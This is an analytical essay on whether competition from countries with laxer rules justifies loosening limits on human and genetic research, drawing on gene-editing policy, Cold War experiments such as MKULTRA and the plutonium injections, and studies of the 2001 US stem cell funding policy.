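# Should competition from countries with weaker research rules loosen ethical limits on human and genetic experiments?

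## The argument and the rules it targets

Most countries restrict what researchers may do to people, human embryos and animals. Committees check studies before they start, regulators examine untested drugs before anyone takes them, and many countries forbid some procedures, such as starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo. Because these restrictions vary, people have repeatedly argued that a country with strict rules will lose ground in science and industry to countries with looser ones, and should therefore relax its own. In recent years the argument has mostly concerned competition between the United States and China in gene editing and drug trials.

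The op-ed *The West is losing the gene editing race*, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website on genetics and biotechnology, makes the argument bluntly. It blames regulation for the West falling behind and concludes, "We must be willing to ease up on the burdensome restrictions" on clinical trials and gene-editing studies. Officials tend to be more careful. Pink Sheet's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* reports that Peter Marks, as head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) division that oversees gene therapies, said the United States might have to reconsider its ban on heritable changes to embryos if other countries allowed them. In June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued for a package of trial reforms by saying the country was "losing ground" to China, according to FDD's *HHS Proposes Clinical Trial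 Reform To Catch Chinese Biotech Sector* (2026). *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* describes similar fears of falling behind laxer countries in British debates about engineered organisms.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The other state's protections are in fact weaker.
2. That weakness gives it a research advantage.
3. Loosening at home would win the advantage back.
4. The gain justifies what the loosening country gives up.

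Evidence for one of these premises doesn't settle the rest, though people often treat it as if it did. Duckworth and Prabhala, in *Clashing Codes of Conduct*, a white paper from the College of William & Mary, strongly accept the first two. They describe China as the "Wild East" of biotechnology, where corruption and thin enforcement undermine ethical standards, and they expect its looser standards to speed up its work. Yet instead of looser limits, they recommend that the United States write down its own bioethical standards, promote them abroad, and have the Pentagon pay for ethical technologies that can compete with those that American rules slow down.

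### The rules

The best-known rules on human experiments, the Nuremberg Code, come from *United States v. Karl Brandt*, the trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. In August 1947 the American judges at Nuremberg set out ten requirements for a permissible experiment on a person, which LSU Law Center's *The Nuremberg Code* reproduces. Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, calls the code the most important document in the history of medical research ethics. The first requirement makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The person must have the legal capacity to consent, must choose free of force, fraud, deceit or pressure, and must know enough about the experiment to make an informed decision. Another requirement is that the scientist in charge must be ready to stop the experiment if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

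In the preamble to *The Nuremberg Code* (1947), the judges noted that defenders of human experiments justify them by results "for the good of society" that no other method can supply. The judges accepted that some experiments are ethical, but laid down principles, including consent, that every experiment must satisfy. Consent is therefore a condition on the pursuit of social benefit rather than one factor to weigh against it.

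The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in June 1964 and has revised it several times since. The 2013 version stated that the goal of generating new knowledge "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research subjects". *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024), a side-by-side comparison, shows that the 2024 revision extended this rule to other purposes of research, including better treatments and the advancement of public health. Under the older wording, someone could have accepted that knowledge never outranks participants but claimed that public health does. The revision also added a paragraph stating that the Declaration's principles still apply in public health emergencies, when new knowledge may be urgently needed. Competition with another country is a different reason for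 urgency, but the argument has the same structure, and it is hard to see why it should be more successful.

Neither document is a statute. In the United States, most day-to-day oversight happens through two procedures. An institutional review board (IRB), which many other countries call an ethics committee, must approve a study on people before it starts, and can demand changes or reject it. A sponsor that wants to give people an unapproved drug must also first file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The IND takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it.

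The FDA's 30-day waiting period is not long. According to *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for speeding up early trials, the wait is comparable in China and Australia. The department finds that American delays come before the wait, in preparing the filing, and after it, in IRB approval and contract negotiation, which together with other requirements can add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. The waiting period therefore does not explain China's lead in registered trials (39% of the world's total in 2024).

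China does have a route with much lighter review. In an investigator-initiated trial, a doctor or hospital starts the study instead of a company, and in China many such trials have needed approval from the hospital but not from the national drug regulator. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Friendlier regulations fuel China’s lead in human gene-editing race* (2018), an extract from a Wall Street Journal report, gives the standard example. Wu Shixiu, a cancer doctor at a hospital west of Shanghai, wanted to treat patients with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The hospital's review board approved his plan in an afternoon. By then, the University of Pennsylvania had spent nearly two years on federal and other requirements for its own CRISPR trial, which had not begun. For this kind of study in those years, premise 1 looks right. But the Western scientists the Journal interviewed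 did not ask for weaker American rules, and many of them wanted an international consensus.

### Two distinctions that the argument tends to blur

Wu's trial used somatic editing, which makes changes to the DNA of a patient's body cells that the patient's children do not inherit. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that is then used to start a pregnancy, so the child and the child's descendants carry the change. The two are easily confused because Chinese researchers have done both. But the early CRISPR trials that the Pulitzer Center described treated adults with serious diseases, while He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, altered embryos that faced no immediate risk from the disease he aimed to prevent.

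In a third kind of work, between these two, researchers edit embryos in the laboratory and never implant them. Writers often use "germline editing" for both this and heritable editing, which causes confusion because many scientists support one but not the other. After He's announcement, the geneticist Eric Lander, the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* reports that they supported laboratory research on germline cells and somatic editing to treat patients. More than 70 countries ban heritable editing, according to a news digest from the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an American group that follows genetic technologies. A figure about Chinese cancer trials does not show whether those bans put anyone at a disadvantage.

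The other distinction is between substantive limits and procedural burdens. Substantive limits, such as consent requirements, ceilings on risk and bans on procedures, restrict what anyone may do to a person, embryo or animal. Procedural burdens are the time, paperwork and expense that come from how an authority administers a rule. Governments can often cut these burdens without changing what researchers may do.

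Congress has in effect blocked clinical trials of heritable editing by restricting FDA spending, although it has not made it a crime to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A law signed on 18 December 2015 barred the FDA from spending money to review any application for research "in which a human embryo is intentionally created or modified" to carry a heritable change. The provision is a rider, an unrelated clause attached to a spending bill, and Congress must renew it each year. By fiscal 2023 the wording also stopped the agency from acknowledging that it had received such an application. An investigational new drug application takes effect only after the FDA receives it, so these applications cannot take effect. Cohen and Adashi (2016), in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*, objected that the rider cut short a debate about a technique that was still far off, and that it also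 covered work on preventing mitochondrial disease, a group of inherited disorders that mothers pass on. They also made the competition argument, warning in a passage quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Scientists Argue the US Ban on Human Gene Editing Will Leave It Behind* that "the United States is ceding its leadership in this arena to other nations".

Duplicate ethics review is a clear example of a procedural burden, because removing it would not change what doctors may do to patients. When a trial without federal funding runs at dozens of American hospitals, each hospital's IRB may review the same document separately. HHS argues that this repetition brings participants no corresponding benefit, and the FDA is considering a rule that would have one board review the trial for all sites. Most federally funded studies already work that way.

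Many rules fall in between. The FDA has usually expected toxicity data from two animal species before a new small-molecule drug is tested in people, and the same HHS plan proposes to accept one species in certain cases. If the second species never reveals a danger that the first one missed, the requirement is a procedural burden and dropping it is harmless. If it sometimes does, dropping it raises the risk to the first volunteers, and the change is substantive whatever the department calls it. Which is true depends on the toxicology and can't be determined from the rule itself. The same goes for Pennsylvania's two years, which included many safety checks as well as paperwork.

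### Races, arbitrage and dumping

The idea of a race to the bottom comes from American company law. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in the 1933 Supreme Court case *Liggett v. Lee*, described how American states had loosened their corporation laws one after another to attract companies. In 1974 the law professor William Cary made a similar charge against Delaware, whose permissive company law had drawn many of the country's largest corporations, and called the process a race for the bottom. Applied to research, the phrase means that countries weaken their rules in turn, each afraid of losing research to the others, until all of them are worse off than if all had stayed strict. Countries that copy one another in abolishing a useless paperwork requirement are not racing to the bottom, because the change does not leave them worse off.

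In regulatory arbitrage, individuals and firms move an activity to the place with the most permissive rules. Researchers do this. MIT Technology Review reported that Americans had been "prowling labs in China" to push embryo editing further than they could at home. Patients do it too, and *Genome Editing among Bioethics and Regulatory Practices* warns of a "genetic tourism" open to those who can afford the journey. Arbitrage can then set off the race, because people at home see treatments and laboratories going elsewhere. *Current and emerging global themes in the bioethics of regenerative medicine* describes that pressure and cites the example of REGROW, an American bill whose backers wanted to keep pace with Japan.

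Ethics dumping is a narrower and worse practice than arbitrage. The European Commission coined the term in 2014 for research that European organisations carry out elsewhere in ways that would be ethically unacceptable in Europe. Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues apply three criteria in *Ethics Dumping*: a partner from a high-income country works in a low- or middle-income one; the work includes something that the partner's home country would prohibit, severely restrict or consider unethical; and it harms or exploits people, institutions, animals or the environment. A company that moves a trial to Australia for quicker approval is engaging in arbitrage but not ethics dumping, because Australia is a high-income country.

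Researchers who work under weaker rules abroad are not always trying to evade the rules at home. Schroeder's *What is ethics dumping?* includes examples of both kinds. One European researcher went to Kenya to experiment on wild-caught primates, which would have been illegal at home. But in a US-funded study of cervical cancer prevention in India, the researchers seem to have believed they were helping. They left 141,000 women in a comparison group without screening that American rules would have required, and 254 women in that group died of the disease.

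Concern about competition can also be a reason to extend stricter rules abroad. In *Outsourcing Ethical Limits*, written after the news of the gene-edited babies, Prince and Thomas ask whether the law should forbid American scientists to take part abroad in research that would be unlawful at home. They note the obvious objection that powerful countries would be imposing their norms on weaker ones. The European Commission took a step toward applying stricter rules abroad in 2018, when it adopted a code of conduct for the research it funds in poor settings. The code prohibits double standards, so researchers must follow the stricter rule wherever they work.

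Ethics dumping also complicates premise 2, because the country with weak protections doesn't always profit from them. In 1995 a team from an American university collected blood from tens of thousands of poor Chinese villagers and exported the samples. According to Schroeder and Chatfield, an American drug company obtained the genetic information, claimed the patents and attracted many millions of dollars in investment. The donors each got a free meal and at most three dollars.

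### A two-state model

A simple game shows when the argument for loosening works on its own terms. Two states start with the same strict rule. Let *a* be the advantage a state takes from its rival by loosening alone, and *c* the loss it suffers at home from loosening, chiefly harm to the people in the experiments. If both loosen, the advantages cancel and each bears only the loss. The table lists the first state's payoff first.

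| | Second state stays strict | Second state loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **First state stays strict** | (0, 0) | (−*a*, *a*−*c*) |
| **First state loosens** | (*a*−*c*, −*a*) | (−*c*, −*c*) |

If the rival stays strict, the first state gets *a*−*c* by loosening and 0 by staying strict. If the rival loosens, the first state gets −*c* by loosening too and −*a* by staying strict. In both cases, loosening is better only if *a* > *c*. When that holds, loosening is what game theorists call a dominant choice, because it is better whatever the rival does. Both states then loosen and end up at −*c*, which is worse than the 0 they started with if *c* is above zero. This race to the bottom has the form of the prisoner's dilemma.

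With *a* = 3 and *c* = 1, a state that loosens its rules gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival is strict, and loses 1 instead of 3 if its rival is loose. So both states loosen their rules, and each loses 1.

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 3, a state that loosens alone gets −2 instead of 0, and one that copies a loose rival gets −3 instead of −1. Unilateral restraint, which means keeping to a limit that the rival rejects or ignores, is therefore the better policy here, even though the rival's laxity lowers the strict state's payoff by 1.

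In this model, the benefit of loosening is *a*−*c* whether or not the rival has already loosened, so "they have dropped their limits, so we must drop ours" is a bad inference. If *a* is larger than *c*, a state had the same reason to loosen before its rival did anything, and if *a* is smaller, the rival's conduct gives it no reason to loosen. The rival's conduct does affect the prospect of an agreement. When *a* > *c* > 0, both states would prefer a pact that kept both strict, provided each could check that the other was complying. The scientists who told the Journal that they wanted international consensus were, in effect, asking for this outcome, the top left cell.

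*c* can also be zero or negative. This happens when a rule is purely a procedural burden, such as the twentieth review of an identical protocol, because cutting it doesn't harm participants and may get them treatment sooner. A state should then cut the rule even if it has no rivals, and no state is worse off if all of them do the same. Much of what reformers propose in the name of competition may be of this kind, in which case the argument for it doesn't depend on competition with China.

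All this rests on three assumptions, and each one lines up with a premise.

Premise 2 of the model is that the advantage comes from the rules. But the op-ed calling for the West to ease up also reported a rumour that the Chinese government was investing $300 billion in gene editing, and spending near that scale would matter under any rules. Moore (2020), in *China's Role in the Global Biotechnology Sector and Implications for U.S. Policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, judged that the biggest risk to American biotechnology probably lay in declining public investment and reduced mobility for top researchers. Public funding for American biotechnology research fell from $33.6 billion in 2010 to $27.7 billion in 2015. Moore did find that Chinese rules helped in one field, CAR-T therapy, which modifies a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Chinese regulators classified it as a medical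 device, which sped up approval, though Moore gave cheaper manufacturing part of the credit. Moving faster also doesn't guarantee new knowledge, and none of the Chinese CRISPR trials had published results when the Journal ran its report in January 2018.

The argument also assumes that matching the rival cancels the rival's advantage (premise 3). A state that loosens late may recover only part of what it lost, because the companies, trained staff and patents are already established elsewhere. With *a* = 3 and *c* = 1 again, a state that recovers only half a unit ends up at −3.5, compared with −3 if it had held out. Loosening late helps only if the recoverable part of the advantage exceeds *c*, and that part may be much smaller than the full loss.

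The third assumption is that harm to participants and national gain belong on one scale (premise 4). If they do, a large enough *a* can outweigh any *c*, however many people are hurt. The Declaration of Helsinki rules out that trade, and a state that followed it would remove the "loosens" options from the table, at least for substantive limits, before estimating any values. Using a single figure for *c* also obscures who is harmed. Companies and governments get most of *a*, while the people in the experiment bear most of *c*, and in the Indian screening study they were women who had no stake in any competition between states.

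## American experiments on people in the early Cold War

In December 1947, four months after the judges at Nuremberg issued their code, two American scientists, Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor, reported on experiments by Unit 731, a secret Japanese army unit that developed germ weapons in occupied Manchuria. Its doctors had infected prisoners with plague and other diseases without their consent and cut some of them open alive. The Protection of Conscience Project's *Complicity after the fact* quotes the Americans' explanation that they could not have obtained such information at home "because of scruples attached to human experimentation". They hoped the doctors who had talked would escape "embarrassment", meaning prosecution.

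General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, granted the staff of Unit 731 immunity in exchange for their data. According to the Nuclear Museum, he thought trials would make the data harder to get. The historian of medicine Susan Lederer, in *The Cold War and Beyond*, puts more weight on the Soviet Union. Soviet forces had taken over the unit's remaining buildings and reports, and American officials wanted to keep the Soviets from learning what the Japanese doctors had told the Americans. The officials also preferred that the American public not hear about the deal.

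The remark about scruples combines premises 1 and 2: the Japanese doctors had no limits, so they knew things that Americans did not. Premise 1 is beyond dispute here. Johnson (2021) supports premise 2, arguing from testimony at a Soviet trial of Japanese personnel in Khabarovsk that the experiments were scientifically rigorous and met American researchers' expectations. But good data do not by themselves give a military advantage. When Japanese troops poured typhoid bacteria into a river that Soviet soldiers drank from, the bacteria lost their potency almost at once, and epidemics connected with the germ tests caused at least 1,300 casualties on the Japanese side.

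The remark also made American research look more ethical than it was. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the American atomic bomb project had injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, apparently without the consent of most of them.

The Unit 731 bargain changed no American rule, but it let the United States collect the results of research that its own principles forbade. The bioethicist Jingbao Nie, whose 2006 article appears in the survey *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, called the bargain complicity in the name of national interest.

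### Two decisions in 1953

On 26 February 1953 the US defense secretary, Charles Wilson, adopted the Nuremberg rules almost word for word for research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. Worry about military competition lay behind his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953). Military medical advisers had told him that tests on people were the only realistic way to develop defences against these weapons. Wilson authorised the tests but added safeguards to the Nuremberg rules. Subjects had to consent in writing before a witness, the head of the service concerned had to approve each experiment, and an existing ban on experimenting on prisoners of war stayed in force.

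Wilson's policy was weak because the Pentagon classified it top secret and did not declassify it until August 1975, so subjects could hardly insist on its protections. In 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate Cold War radiation experiments. One of its early documents, posted by the National Security Archive, lists as an open question how many people in the department and among its contractors had ever known of the policy. The Army later gave LSD, a powerful hallucinogen, to 16 people without their knowledge and interrogated them under its influence, which is hard to reconcile with Wilson's policy.

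On 13 April, less than seven weeks after Wilson's memorandum, CIA director Allen Dulles approved MKULTRA, a programme of research into chemical and biological means of controlling behaviour. Richard Helms, who proposed the programme, wrote that the research would help the country defend itself against "a foe who might not be as restrained" in using such techniques. Wilson's rules did not bind the CIA because it was outside his department. Most of what the public knows about MKULTRA comes from Senate inquiries in 1975–77, whose findings are in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977).

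That fear was already several years old. In 1947 the Navy had begun looking for truth drugs after hearing that the Soviets were getting "amazing results" with them. The CIA approved a similar programme in 1950, and that October, according to The Intercept (2026), it picked 25 North Korean prisoners of war as its first subjects. The claim about the 25 prisoners comes from a book by John Marks, but newly declassified files confirm lie-detector tests on Korean prisoners and plans for more invasive ones. American newspapers had begun using the word "brainwashing" to explain why prisoners in communist hands confessed to things they had not done. In January 1952 the head of the CIA's medical staff wrote that there was "ample evidence" of drugs, electric shock and possibly hypnosis in communist interrogations, and that it was hard not to become "rabid about our apparent laxity".

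### What MKULTRA did

In 1973 Helms, by then director of the CIA, had the MKULTRA files destroyed, but seven boxes of financial records were missed, and the CIA found them in 1977. These records cover 149 subprojects and list 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities, 12 hospitals or clinics and three prisons. Most of these people and institutions did not know that the CIA was paying for the work.

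The work ranged from hypnosis and sleep research to magicians' tricks for slipping someone a drug. By the CIA's count, 14 subprojects definitely tested drugs or alcohol on volunteers, 19 probably did, and six used people who did not know they were being tested. At a federal institution for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, prisoners who volunteered to take hallucinogens received the drug they were addicted to as a reward, which fits poorly with the free choice that the Nuremberg judges required.

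Undercover officers of the Bureau of Narcotics tested LSD on unwitting people for the CIA. An officer might meet a stranger in a bar, invite him to a CIA safehouse and put the drug in his food or drink, sometimes while someone from the CIA watched through a one-way mirror. Nobody examined the subjects beforehand, no medical staff attended, and nobody checked later for lasting effects.

The CIA also drugged government scientists without their knowledge. On 19 November 1953, at a cabin in Maryland where Army and CIA scientists were meeting, two CIA chemists, Sidney Gottlieb and Robert Lashbrook, served Cointreau laced with LSD. They waited about 20 minutes after the drinkers had finished before telling them. One of the drinkers, an Army germ-warfare scientist named Frank Olson, began showing signs of paranoia and severe depression. Lashbrook took him to New York to see an allergist who had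 no degree in psychiatry but had worked with LSD on indirect CIA funding. At about 2:30 in the morning on 28 November, Olson crashed through the closed window of the tenth-floor hotel room he was sharing with Lashbrook and fell to his death. The CIA helped his family get death benefits but did not tell them about the LSD.

The CIA's general counsel called the failure to take reasonable precautions "culpable negligence". On 12 February 1954 Dulles sent Gottlieb a letter faulting him for neglecting Olson's rights, but the CIA assured Gottlieb that the letter was not a reprimand and would not go on his record. On the same day the CIA's inspector general reviewed another subproject run by the same officials. One of its aims was to observe how unwitting people behaved under questioning after receiving a drug, and it continued until 1963.

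The inspector general's staff came across these tests that year during a wider survey, and their report led the CIA to stop them. The report criticised the tests on both ethical and scientific grounds. The people running them were not qualified observers and could rarely reach a subject after the first few hours. Some subjects had been ill for days, and at least one had gone to hospital. Senate investigators later found that the CIA had waived its ordinary controls to keep this work secret, so its most sensitive experiments received less review than its routine business. They concluded that continuing the tests for ten years after the danger was known showed "a fundamental disregard for the value of human life".

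### How communist interrogators got confessions

To find out whether the communists possessed a secret technique, the CIA commissioned a study from two doctors at Cornell, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, who finished it in April 1956, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*. The version published that summer, *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956), drew on experts on the communist police and on Army and Air Force investigations. Hinkle and Wolff also examined people recently released from communist prisons, some over weeks, with follow-up over months. These included people who had cooperated with their captors and people who had resisted.

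The two doctors concluded that there was no new technique. The methods were refinements of police practice, much of it older than the Russian Revolution. The tsar's secret police had held suspects indefinitely without trial, in filth, on inadequate food and under continuous interrogation. The Soviet police organised these methods better and added an interrogator who argued communist doctrine with the prisoner. Chinese interrogators adapted the Soviet methods and relied more on indoctrination. The false confessions had alarmed Americans, but the doctors considered them the expected result of such treatment. American investigators reviewed every report they could find of drugged confessions since the Soviet purge trials of the 1930s and found no substantial evidence that a drug had played an important part in any of them.

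John Gittinger, a psychologist who had worked for the CIA, told the senators in 1977 that the agency had reached much the same view by 1962 or 1963. It had concluded that there was no exotic, drug-based process of brainwashing, and that isolation, long stress and interrogation could produce the same changes in a person. He blamed the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, about a brainwashed assassin, for making "something impossible look plausible".

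These findings are consistent with premise 1, since prisoners in communist countries had very little protection and their captors did things to them that American law forbade. They give much less support to premise 2, because the captors gained confessions, many of them false, and some propaganda value, but no scientific lead that the United States needed to match. The CIA's medical chief had inferred a research programme from the cruelty of the interrogations, but the cruelty alone turned out to be enough to explain the results.

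Hinkle and Wolff could study only past interrogations, so their work did not rule out a Soviet discovery in the laboratory. Helms still believed such a discovery was possible in 1964, when he warned of Soviet activity with covertly administered chemicals. But his warning was about Soviet intentions, and the case that the Soviets had an advantage was no stronger than it had been in 1953.

### The officials' defence

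The officials had real reasons for fear. The CIA had received reports that the Soviet Union was working intensively to produce LSD and had tried to buy the world's supply. One CIA officer later testified that "we were literally terrified", because no other substance they knew of seemed so dangerous in the wrong hands. In April 1953 most American prisoners were still in Korea, so nobody could yet examine them. If an enemy had been able to turn a captured agent or pilot with a pill, a great many people might have died because American officials didn't understand how it worked. A responsible official couldn't assume that no such pill existed. *Truth Drugs in Interrogation*, an article in the CIA's journal, made a modest version of this case, arguing that even if ethics kept Western services from using such drugs, they had to be ready for an adversary who did.

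Helms also argued that anyone the CIA drugged in the field would be unaware of it, so tests on people who knew what they were taking would give "a false sense of accomplishment". The argument has some merit, since a person who expects a hallucinogen will probably react differently from one who doesn't.

The argument supports some of what the CIA did but not the rest. Fear of an unknown drug is a good reason to study it, to question returned prisoners about it, as Hinkle and Wolff did without drugging anyone, and to give it to informed volunteers so that soldiers can learn to recognise its effects. Secret tests on strangers mainly taught the CIA how to use the drug on others. The inspector general accepted that the tests might help in perfecting ways to deliver the drug and in noting its outward effects, which are an attacker's concerns. The Senate investigators found that the programme's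 defensive purpose "soon became secondary" to getting information from enemy agents or controlling them. Uncertainty was also a weaker excuse after 1956 than in 1953, yet the testing ran for seven more years.

The standards of the time do not excuse the officials either. In 1957 the CIA's inspector general warned that the public must not learn that the agency was engaged in "unethical and illicit activities". In November 1964 Helms admitted that "we have no answer to the moral issue" when he asked, unsuccessfully, for permission to resume the tests.

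As far as anyone can now tell, the programme produced little. By 1957 the CIA had six drugs ready for use and had tried them on 33 people in six operations, a number that had grown by 1963. Hinkle and Wolff had reached its main conclusion about mind control by interviewing people. The destroyed files may have recorded more, but by 1964 Helms was complaining that the programme left the CIA with "the illusion of a capability". In the two-state model, the CIA accepted a sure loss, *c*, to match an advantage, *a*, that nobody had shown to exist.

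### Plutonium, consent and secrecy

The plutonium injections are harder to criticize because they produced useful knowledge. Doctors on the atomic bomb project needed to know how much plutonium a worker could safely absorb. According to the Nuclear Museum, they had concluded by 1944 that only a controlled experiment on people would tell them. They injected 18 patients with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium, none of whom could expect any medical benefit. In 1995, the committee that Clinton appointed accepted that the work was meant to protect workers and the nation, and that the plutonium results still help to protect people in the nuclear industry. It nevertheless judged the experiments unethical, with the possible exception of the polonium injections, whose subjects seem to have volunteered.

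The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* describes experiments in which doctors gave patients plutonium or uranium. All the evidence suggests that none of the patients at Rochester, New York, knew they were in an experiment that could not help them. A Chicago doctor recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit, although there was no prospect of benefit. The Chicago doctors chose people who were close to death, so that cancer would have no time to develop. Elsewhere doctors misdiagnosed some patients, and a few lived for more than 20 years. The committee could not determine whether the plutonium had harmed anyone. But the Rochester doctors intended the uranium doses to reach the point of detectable injury, and the sixth patient's dose apparently did.

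The useful results did not depend on the deception. The committee saw no reason why the doctors could not have asked for volunteers, and people had written to the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb project in 1947, to volunteer for radiation research. Recruiting them might have taken longer, but the country would have got its safety limits without breaking the consent rule. On this evidence premise 3 fails, because dropping consent gained at most some time.

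National security does not explain the secrecy any better. The committee concluded that when the commission decided in 1947 to keep the injections secret, it was concerned about lawsuits and public reaction. In the 1970s officials falsely told relatives that follow-up examinations concerned the patients' past medical treatment. Uranium injections with no prospect of benefit also continued in Boston from 1953 to 1957, on 11 patients with terminal conditions. One was a trauma victim who had arrived unconscious and was never identified, so no one could have consented on the patient's behalf.

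Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains only part of this history. In its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments counted nearly 4,000 federally sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most served ordinary medical research, and most used small tracer doses that probably hurt no one. Doctors in the 1940s and 1950s commonly experimented on patients without telling them, even when rivalry played no part. The committee still blamed officials and researchers for failing to protect people who could not benefit from the experiments, and thought the worst lasting harm might be public distrust.

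It also found in 1995 that the government could still do secret research on people and, under some conditions, waive their consent. In 1990 the FDA had let the Pentagon give soldiers unapproved drugs without their consent. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, later tightened the rules for its own classified studies. Under the rules described in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy*, a review board that includes someone from outside the government must approve each study in advance, and nobody may waive consent.

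## Stem cell research in the United States, South Korea and Japan

Because the CIA destroyed its files, nobody can say exactly what the United States gained from its Cold War experiments. The debate over human embryonic stem cells half a century later was public, and researchers have since counted thousands of scientific papers to find out whether restricting the work made the country lose its lead.

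A stem cell can renew itself and can also turn into more specialised cells. Stem cells in an adult's blood or other tissues mostly produce the cell types of that tissue, whereas stem cells from an early embryo can become any of the more than 200 types in the body. In 1998 James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate such cells from human embryos. Biologists hoped to use them to study early development and eventually to grow replacement tissue for patients. Laboratories can keep the cells from one embryo dividing as a culture, called a line, and share them. Starting a line meant destroying the embryo, which many people opposed on moral grounds.

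### What the 2001 policy restricted

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) traces how the American rules developed. From 1995 Congress barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so Thomson relied on a company, Geron. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, offered to pay for work on existing stem cell lines, but it had made no grants by the time President Clinton left office. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal money for research on lines that already existed, but not for deriving new lines or working on them. The policy did not limit private, state or local money. President Obama repealed it in March 2009.

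The policy banned no experiments and opened the first regular route to federal grants for the field, though scientists had hoped for a wider one. But researchers who used federal money for old lines and private money for new ones had to keep two physically separate laboratories, as several Harvard professors did. The duplicate laboratories saved no embryos, though a defender could reply that this was not their purpose, because the policy concerned what taxpayers paid for.

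Israel, Singapore, Sweden and Britain all had more permissive policies. But premise 1 needs care here, because a country can permit a procedure and still have strong protections. *Globalization of Stem Cell Science* describes the British approach as permissive but "highly regulated", with a public authority that strictly licenses the work.

### Counting papers

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, was the first to try to measure the damage. He concluded that the United States was "falling uncharacteristically behind", according to The Daily Princetonian's *U.S. lags in stem cell work, study finds* (2005).

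The claim reached the newspapers a year later through a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, *An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006). Owen-Smith and McCormick searched the literature from November 1998 to the end of 2004 and kept the 132 articles whose researchers had used or derived human embryonic stem cells. They found that non-American papers were increasing faster than American ones, with the American share falling from about a third in 2002 to a quarter in 2004. They warned that the center of the field might shift abroad.

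*Stem Cell Spin* (2006), a rebuttal in The New Atlantis, a journal that supported Bush's policy, gave the numbers behind those shares. The third was 3 papers out of 10, and the quarter was 20 out of 77. With only ten papers in the first count, one more or one fewer American paper would have moved the share by about ten percentage points, and American output had grown almost sevenfold. The rebuttal also noted that more than 85% of the papers worldwide had used lines eligible for federal money, although foreign scientists were free to use others. However, it wrongly credited Americans with 46% of all publications, a figure that the letter gives as the American share of the institutions that had published.

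Some of Owen-Smith and McCormick's other results fit poorly with their warning. American institutions were entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones, and American papers appeared in more influential journals. They also put papers by international teams in a separate category, so a paper by an American and an Israeli laboratory did not count as American. This affects the comparison because foreign partnerships were one of the main ways Americans coped with the policy.

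The New Atlantis also made a moral argument that did not depend on any count. Its editors held that the limit should stand even if it "crippled" American stem cell science, because public money should not support the destruction of embryos. Anyone who holds that view rejects premise 4 outright and has no need to show that the policy did little harm to American stem cell science.

Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research Related to Human Embryonic Stem Cells*, used a larger set of papers, the research articles that cited Thomson's 1998 paper. He compared each country's share of these articles with its share of articles citing the 1998 paper that introduced RNA interference, a method of switching genes off, and with its share of articles citing 50 other prominent papers from that year. The United States produced 36% of the articles citing Thomson, 47% of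 those citing the RNA interference paper and 46% of those citing the 50 prominent papers. Israel's share of the articles citing Thomson was 6.5 times as large as its share of those citing the 50 prominent papers, and Singapore's was 8.8 times as large.

This is good evidence for premise 2 in two small countries that combined permissive rules with government money. It is weaker evidence for China, which also did better than expected in RNA interference, a field with no embryo rules to relax. Levine thought economic growth and rising spending on science probably explained China's result. Japan and France did worse than expected in both fields, so their embryo rules can explain only part of their shortfall.

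### The estimate of what the policy cost

Furman and colleagues tried to isolate the policy's effect by tracking, year by year, who cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same years in a similar, unaffected group. For example, if the American share of citations fell by ten percentage points in stem cells and four in RNA interference, the estimated effect of the policy would be a six-point drop, assuming the share would otherwise have changed equally in both fields.

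After 2001, American research building on the early stem cell papers ran an estimated 35–40% below the expected level. Most of the loss came early, with output about 59% below expectation in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Researchers at the 25 top-ranked American universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but showed no loss after that. Wealthy universities could replace federal money, while scientists at poorer institutions had fewer ways around the rule. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, which opened in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006.

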